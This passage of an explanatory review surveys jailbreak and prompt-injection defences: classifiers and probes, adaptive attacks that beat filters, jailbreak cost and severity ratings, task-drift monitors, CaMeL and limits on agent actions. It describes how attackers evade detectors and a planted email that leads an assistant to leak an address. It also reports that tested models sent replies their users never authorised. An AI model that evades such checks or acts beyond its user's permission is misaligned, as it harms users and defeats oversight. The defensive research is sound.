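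where *z* is the averaged score before conversion into a probability. For scores of −4, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.2%, 0.7% and 99%. The training signal comes almost entirely from the passage that looks harmful, and the harmless opening hardly counts. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

If the probe's score is high enough, as it is for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores as 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier), which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

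Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a jailbreak as a serious vulnerability if it answered more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
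| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the systems need less extra compute. If the first system adds roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the last one adds less than 1%.

Most of the fall in refusals seems to come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%.

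The evidence for greater robustness is also weak. If the final system were no better than the first, testers would find an average of about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The two systems protected different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues don't give a block rate for the final system to compare with the 95% from 2025.

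Testers found no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,736 hours. The paid programme also found none for the two classifiers in sequence, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. So the final system may also have a universal jailbreak that the programme's testers missed.

### Training a model to reason about a policy

A developer can also use written rules to train the model itself. OpenAI introduced one such method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The method teaches the model the rules directly, rather than leaving it to infer them from examples of good refusals, as ordinary safety training does.

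To produce the training examples, the developers give a model a prompt and the relevant part of the safety policy, and the model reasons about how the policy applies. A second model grades the results against the policy, and the developers keep the best ones. They then remove the policy text from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, in which a grader with access to the policy rewards answers that follow it.

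Training a model to reason about written safety rules should help it recognise harm in unfamiliar forms, because a rule can cover a poem or cipher that never appeared in training. The model can work out what the user is asking for, then check that against the rule. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, which didn't reason before answering.

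Later results show that reasoning doesn't remove the weakness. Meincke and colleagues found that persuasion still worked on the reasoning models they tested, and Galisai and colleagues found that restyled requests often worked on GPT-5.4. Neither study compared the same model with and without deliberative alignment, so they don't show how much it helped. Reasoning also can't establish facts missing from the text, such as whether a security test is genuine.

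### Published attacks and adaptive attackers

Two papers from late 2025 seem to disagree about how well filters work. Xin, Chen and colleagues (December 2025) concluded in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that at least one filter could detect nearly every published jailbreak they tried. They applied up to ten known attacks to 417 harmful requests and ran six filters on the prompts and replies. They also tested the filters on 417 harmless prompts about the same topics.

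The table shows results for GPT-4o under two fluent attacks, Crescendo and TAP, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The GradSafe filter analyses a model's gradients, which measure how small changes in its parameters would change its output.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | TAP attempts that passed | Crescendo attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 35% | 23% |
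| Llama Guard | 6% | 28% | 4% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 63% | 48% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 21% | 3% |
| o3 | 14% | 2% | 1% |

The last two columns include attempts that GPT-4o refused anyway, so the combined success rates would be lower.

Counting an attack as caught when at least one filter flags it is a weak standard here. Prompt Guard flagged every attack, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so its results don't show that it can distinguish the two. A developer who blocked whatever any of the six filters flagged would block all the harmless prompts too.

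The results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that Xin and colleagues used as a filter, are much better evidence. It caught nearly all the attacks and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were deliberately close to harmful topics, so its false alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. It took about seven seconds and cost about one cent to check each Crescendo conversation. That may be acceptable for high-risk requests, but checking every request this way would be slow and expensive.

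Two months earlier, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) had tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their attack to suit it. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

Four of the 12 defences were filters. Attackers got past Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor in over 90% of cases, and past PIGuard in 71%. Training a model on known attacks didn't work much better. For one such defence, the attack success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Circuit breakers, which had stopped most single-message attacks in earlier tests, failed every time.

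Both papers can be right, mainly because they measure different things. Xin and colleagues measured what share of a fixed list of attacks each filter caught, and none of those attacks had been changed to evade the filters. Nasr and colleagues measured how often an attacker who keeps trying eventually gets through. A filter that catches 99% of attempts scores very well on the first measure, but someone who makes hundreds of attempts will probably still get past it, and an adaptive attacker also learns from each failure.

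The papers also tested different problems. Nasr and colleagues tested the four filters against prompt injections, so their figures don't directly measure how well the filters detect jailbreaks. Their automated attackers could read the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker usually can't, and they didn't test o3. Both papers tested Prompt Guard but cite releases from different years, which may explain why it flagged every harmless prompt in one and missed most attacks in the other.

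These differences make it risky to apply the 90% figure to every jailbreak filter. Fixed attack lists still can't prove that a defence is secure, because a defence can be tuned to the list. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation should try as hard as possible to break the defence, and that even failing to break it doesn't prove it secure. Evaluations should also include human attackers. In a selected set of scenarios, a group of them succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. By this standard, Anthropic's paid testing is better evidence than its 95% block rate. The August 2026 audit was an easy test because it used unadapted public prompts, yet several defences failed it.

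### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Nasr and colleagues still call detectors useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add. A developer might go further and argue that a filter doesn't have to be unbeatable if it makes attacks too difficult for most people.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, estimated this cost for four models in July 2026. It combined more than 60 public jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

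| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

A difference of this size would discourage a curious teenager or a small-time criminal. Failed attempts also give the provider more chances to notice the attacker, and a disguised request that succeeds may get a worse answer.

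Sharma and colleagues make a related argument about tasks with many steps. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of getting all ten. They call this calculation illustrative, and it probably understates the attacker's chances, because the steps wouldn't be independent in practice and she could try a different jailbreak on each question that failed.

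A more serious weakness of the cost argument is that attackers can share what they find. If 1,000 people use a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to discover before the developer notices and blocks it, the cost is $14.20 per person. A well-funded group trying to build a weapon could easily afford the full $14,200.

Attackers can also choose another model. If Grok 4.5 is good enough for the task, the relevant price is $58, no matter how much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on safeguards. Strong protection on one model therefore matters most when that model can do something that weakly protected models can't.

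### How current models compare

Two models withstood the combinations of known techniques that FAR.AI tried. The search didn't adapt to each model's defences, so the result is weak evidence of how they would fare against an expert who spends weeks on one system. FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum standard. Because FAR.AI tested complete products, the results don't show how much of the protection came from safety training and how much from separate classifiers.

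Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. This is a fair criticism of comparing counts, but it doesn't explain why the same search found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Gemini and none in two competitors.

Outside testers could add to such comparisons, but they can't always publish what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks as locked down. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme accepts reports from anyone and lets them publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

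In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks of AI safety risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives early results showing that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. This fits the earlier results on gradual escalation, though the article gives no rates.

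Within 15 attacks, attackers using prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Anthropic's models did almost as well as Google's. Argon's low rate doesn't show that Google has fixed the weakness FAR.AI found, because Argon is a newer model and prompt injection is a different attack.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also does private evaluations for AI developers and built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, so its published conflict-of-interest policy matters.

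Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave out the separate classifier, so the model's own training is the only defence left.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed why counting jailbreaks isn't enough. In June 2026, the model became unavailable within days of launch and stayed unavailable for about three weeks. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* traces this to a bypass Amazon had found, which presented security work as an ordinary programming request. The US government then put export restrictions on Fable 5 and the related Mythos models. AI Frontiers attributes the suspension to the model's cyber capabilities. The two accounts are compatible, because a bypass matters only if the model can do something dangerous.

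The bypass seems to have been a semantic jailbreak, because it worked through an innocent description of the task. But Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the bypass was minor, since less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same security flaws. If so, Fable 5 gave an attacker little that other models couldn't.

Anthropic responded by proposing a scale for cyber jailbreaks, which SecurityBrief UK reports runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar framework. It also covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

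| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

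The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how much the others can change that rating. According to Techzine, the Fable 5 bypass would score 0 for capability gain and so get a low rating, even though it was easy to use.

The baseline for capability gain also rises as freely available models improve. Suppose a jailbreak gets a protected model to write attacks that no freely available system can match. The jailbreak scores high today, but it will score 0 if an open-weight model can write the same attacks in 2028, even though the protected model's reply hasn't changed. This scoring method is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but falling scores might reflect more capable unprotected models instead of better safeguards.

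The Forum is accepting comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

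## Defences that do not depend on recognising the attack

Some defences don't need to recognise the attack, because they check whether a model has strayed from the task its user set or limit the damage a misled model can do. Researchers designed most of them for prompt injection, where the user is honest and their request shows what the model should be doing. Trained classifiers, by contrast, have to recognise the forbidden content, and a rating scale is useful only after someone has found a jailbreak.

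### Detecting a change of task

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a planted instruction to do something else. A filter would have to decide whether the page looks like an attack. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) looked instead for the effect on the model, which they call task drift. This means that the model takes on a task from the outside text. It differs from persona drift because the model's character needn't change.

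Their method, TaskTracker, records the model's activations after it has read only the user's request, and again after it has also read the outside text. It then subtracts one from the other:

activation delta = activations(request + outside text) − activations(request alone)

Harmless text changes the activations too, so a linear classifier has to learn which changes indicate a new task. Suppose again that the activations were lists of two numbers. If the request alone gives (4, 1), adding a harmless page might give (6, 1), and adding a page with a planted task might give (6, 4). The deltas are (2, 0) and (2, 3), so a classifier that relied on the second number would flag only the page with the planted task.

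Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on questions paired with Wikipedia paragraphs, some of which contained an extra harmless task. They left jailbreaks and malicious instructions out of the training data but included them in the test. On all six open models they tried, the best classifier had an AUC of at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

The classifier might have been reacting to any question in the text. A control experiment tested this by inserting the same questions into harmless paragraphs, either as ordinary prose or as instructions to the model. In one model, Phi-3 3.8B, activations from two early layers barely separated the two sets (AUCs of 0.62 and 0.58), but those from later layers separated them almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the later layers represent an instruction differently from a mention of the same question.

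TaskTracker did less well on a private Microsoft collection with longer documents, more languages and subtler attacks. Its AUC fell to 0.934, below the 0.959 of a Microsoft text classifier trained on similar data. Retraining TaskTracker on that data raised its AUC to 0.989.

TaskTracker's deltas were about as large when the model ignored the planted task as when it carried it out. The method therefore detects that a model has registered an instruction, whether or not the model carries it out. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly what the activations capture.

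### What happened when people attacked it

In the original study, TaskTracker withstood two handwritten attacks, but that is a weak test. Many of the same researchers then ran a public contest, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised message. They knew how each defence worked and could try as often as they liked. A second phase used improved defences.

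The researchers later reran the defences on every email that had made the assistant use its sending tool. The table also shows how many teams beat each defence in one difficult setting, where they had to extract a figure from another email, and how many attempts successful teams made before their first success:

| Defence | Attacks detected, phase 1 | Attacks detected, phase 2 | Teams that got through | Average attempts before success |
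|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 32% | 506 |

The ranges cover different versions of a defence. The last two columns come from phase 1.

TaskTracker clearly did better than the text classifier, but many teams still beat it. According to a leaderboard from the contest, 13 teams beat even the version that detected 99.8% of the phase 2 attacks when the assistant was Phi-3, and three beat it when the assistant was GPT-4o-mini. This matches what Nasr and colleagues found with other detectors.

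Getting past the detectors seemed to weaken the attacks. In phase 1, about 19% of the detected emails made the assistant use its sending tool, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Some of the difference may come from participants who sent harmless emails to probe the defences.

False alarms would be a nuisance. Two versions of TaskTracker wrongly flagged 4.0% and 5.7% of 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, or about five a day for someone who receives 100. No team's attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in phase 2 when all the defences were combined, but the combination flagged 10% of the Enron emails.

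An attacker who can read a detector's score can also optimise an attack against it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) tested a classifier that reads the activations of one layer of Qwen3-4B. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected every ordinary injection, but only 48% after the attacker optimised a suffix against its score. The same suffix lowered a separate text classifier's detection rate only from 62.5% to 60%. This supports combining detectors that use different evidence, although the attacker optimised the suffix against only one of the two.

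*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) improved these classifiers by asking the model to classify its input before the classifier reads its activations. This raised detection on unfamiliar datasets by up to about 4 AUC points. TaskTracker similarly asks the model to list the tasks it is about to carry out, though an early test on Mistral 7B suggested that TaskTracker could work without this request.

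### Checking an agent's actions

A monitor can also compare an agent's actions with the user's request. *DriftNet* (2026) detected 98.5% of 775 successful attacks this way, compared with 57.9% for a classifier that used surface features. The gap was largest when the agent carried out the attacker's task only partly or after a delay. *DriftNet* detected 93% of delayed attacks, and the surface classifier detected 17%. The surface classifier also raised an alarm for 17% of the attacks that the agent had resisted, because the attacker's words were still in the record.

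*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains why a monitor that checks whether each action follows from the user's request is harder to evade than a filter. An attacker can keep rewriting an email until it passes a filter, but can't change the user's request.

This advantage disappears in a jailbreak. The attacker writes the request, so an agent that does exactly what it asks shows no task drift.

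### Limiting what a misled model can do

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer uses ordinary software to cap refunds. The cap works even if the worker believes a lie, and OpenAI wants similar limits for agents.

Developers can use source-sink analysis to decide where limits are needed. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, such as an email it reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or opening a link. An attacker needs both, so the developer can put the safeguard on sending messages and let the agent read emails freely.

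Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a rule under which an agent may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change or send data. This rule excludes many useful assistants, including ordinary email assistants, which have all three.

Links need particular care because opening a web address can send private data to the website's owner, possibly without the user noticing. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, decides which addresses an agent can open automatically. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses that are already public. If the exact address is on record, the agent can open it automatically. If not, the agent has to find another source or the user gets a warning.

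OpenAI chose Safe Url over a list of trusted websites because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere, and a strict list would cause too many warnings. Safe Url doesn't have to determine why the agent is opening a link. But it protects only against leaks through the link's address, not against false or manipulative text on a page.

*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the change a significant improvement but warns that small amounts of information can still leak. The blog's author had reported the original flaw to OpenAI almost three years earlier and found ways around the first fix.

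### A deceptive email

Suppose an employee asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's emails and confirm a meeting with her colleague Priya. One email claims to be from human resources and falsely says that company policy requires the assistant to send the employee's home address to an outside verification service.

1. The model believes the email and prepares a message containing her home address.
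2. Before the message goes out, ordinary software compares the recipient with the addresses she has already used. Priya's address is among them, but the verification service's isn't.
3. The software holds the message and shows her the recipient and the full text.
4. She never asked for this message, so she declines. The reply to Priya goes out as usual.

No part of the system recognised the email as an attack. The email fooled the model, but the software only compares addresses, so a persuasive story has no effect on it.

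The user can still approve a malicious message by mistake. If the email fools the model half the time and she approves one in ten of the resulting messages, the attack succeeds 5% of the time instead of 50%. She might approve more if the assistant asked too often. OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can train people to click through without thinking.

The address check also misses attacks that don't need a new recipient. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker built to test the agent in the Atlas browser. In one demonstration, a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive, whose address may well have been familiar. A stricter rule would require consent for every email, and OpenAI says its agents ask for confirmation before some consequential actions, including sending email.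 But no rule about sending would help if the attacker only wanted the summary to contain a lie, such as a claim that a meeting had been cancelled.

### Separating the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he called "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years.

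CaMeL divides the work between two language models and a program called an interpreter. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the division:

- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that this plan is a Python program.
- A quarantined model reads the outside text and extracts information from it, but can't use any tools.
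- The interpreter runs the plan, keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every use of a tool.

In the example, the plan would be to fetch the emails, summarise them and send Priya a confirmation. The false email can't add a step that sends the home address to a verification service, because the privileged model wrote the plan without reading that email.

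Fixing the plan isn't enough, because an attacker could try to change the data the plan uses. For example, if the assistant had to look up Priya's address in an email, a planted email could supply a different one. The interpreter would record that the address came from untrusted text, so the policy could block the message or require the user's consent.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions, and completed a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a "comparatively modest utility cost" and says it should fall as models get better at planning and writing code.

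With *DRIFT* (2025), another defence that uses rules to constrain the agent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.35% of the time and the agent completed 51% of its tasks. When the researchers adapted the attack to the defence by hand, the rates rose to 2.05% and 55%. An attack is unlikely to make an agent more useful, so the rise in completed tasks is probably noise, and the small rise in successful attacks may be too.

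AgentDojo may also make these defences look better than they would against human attackers. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, its attacks use simple templates, and even a small text classifier reduced their success to 8%. The simplicity of the attacks matters less for CaMeL than for a detector, because CaMeL's fixed plan works the same way however the attacker words the email.

Restricting the influence of outside text makes an agent less useful the more its task relies on that text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that lets no outside text influence its actions is safe if the claim is false, but it also ignores a genuine approval. The same problem would arise if the employee told her assistant to do whatever human resources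 needed, because the assistant's plan would then have to depend on the email.

CaMeL's guarantees also depend on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some Python features, such as error handling, make it difficult to prove where information can flow.

### When the answer itself is the harm

Limits on actions can stop some jailbreaks. For example, a refund cap still blocks an excessive refund when the user herself has talked a support agent into it. But if she gets a chatbot to write instructions for a weapon, the harm is in the reply, and there is no later action to block. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, wouldn't help either, because it treats the user's request as trusted.

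A developer can try to recognise the forbidden reply or keep the model in character with activation capping. It can also restrict who can use a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions in September 2026. The developer then has to assess each applicant, but not the purpose of every prompt.

How well this works depends on how the developer withholds the capability. If the public model can't do the task, no jailbreak can make it do so. If it can do the task but has learned to refuse, or if a filter blocks the request, a jailbreak may still get through. Restricting access also shuts out honest people who can't prove their profession.

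A developer can also act on repeated attempts from one account. The averages of 89 to 506 attempts in the email contest suggest that most attackers need practice. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises operators to log failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

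Suppose that each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 50% chance of being flagged, that the two never happen together, and that the provider suspends an account after three flags. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the suspension is

1 − (0.50/0.51)³ ≈ 5.8%.

Without suspensions, the attacker would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. Suspensions therefore make a large difference if she has only one account. With 20 accounts, her chance of success rises to about 70%, so the effectiveness of suspensions also depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

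Suspending accounts after repeated flags could also affect honest users. With a 1% false alarm rate, an honest user who sends 1,000 messages gets about ten flags, so a permanent limit of three would eventually suspend almost every regular user. The provider could have a person review the flags first, or count only recent flags, but patient attackers could get around the second option by spreading out their attempts.

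### Whether the weakness is permanent

OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering (manipulation through lies and false trust) better than a human agent, but says using such a model won't always be feasible or worth the cost. Three months earlier, it had said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully "solved", much like scams on the web. Both statements can be true, because a model could be harder to fool than most people and still be fooled sometimes.

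Models appear to be getting better at resisting these attacks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed the contest emails on models that hadn't been part of the contest, 58% succeeded against GPT-4o and 23% against GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting. They then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks, of which 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. But nobody had adapted either set to the models being tested, so a persistent attacker could probably succeed more often. The tests didn't include people, so they can't show whether models resist manipulation better than humans do.

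The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that prompt injection differs from scams because it exploits a technical flaw rather than human weaknesses such as inattention. Language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from planted ones. David C contrasts this flaw with SQL injection, which programmers can now prevent by sending instructions and data to the database separately, so that it never treats the data as an instruction. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, so he calls it "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that no complete fix will ever exist.

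The findings of Ye and colleagues on role tags support this account of the flaw, but they don't show that it is permanent. Researchers are trying to build the missing boundary into models. One method Red Hat describes, ASIDE, rotates the internal representation of every token that the application has marked as data. This gives the model a signal, independent of the wording, that those tokens are data. Red Hat considers the method promising but not yet perfect.

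Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data wouldn't stop false claims from misleading an agent. "The department head approved this" isn't an instruction, so an agent can correctly treat it as data and still be wrong to believe it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can block every such lie without also blocking some true statements. Their automated attacker, which kept changing the context of its requests, succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted over 99% of fixed attacks.

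They also tested Meta's SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. The user had authorised only reading tasks, such as a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to any emails. When the email claimed the assistant had authorisation, SecAlign replied 88% of the time and the ordinary Llama model 54%. Without that claim, the rates were 85% and 50%. The false claim therefore made little difference. The larger problem was that both models often acted without the user's permission, and SecAlign's training seems to have made this worse, at least in this setting.

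A person could also fall for a false approval, so OpenAI's comparison with social engineering fits this part of the problem better than The Decoder acknowledges. A careful employee would check with the department head, and an agent could check a reliable record of approvals if it had access to one. A more intelligent model might be better at noticing when to check, but it can't verify the approval without such a record.

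OpenAI and David C both recommend limits outside the model in the meantime. David C adds that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.
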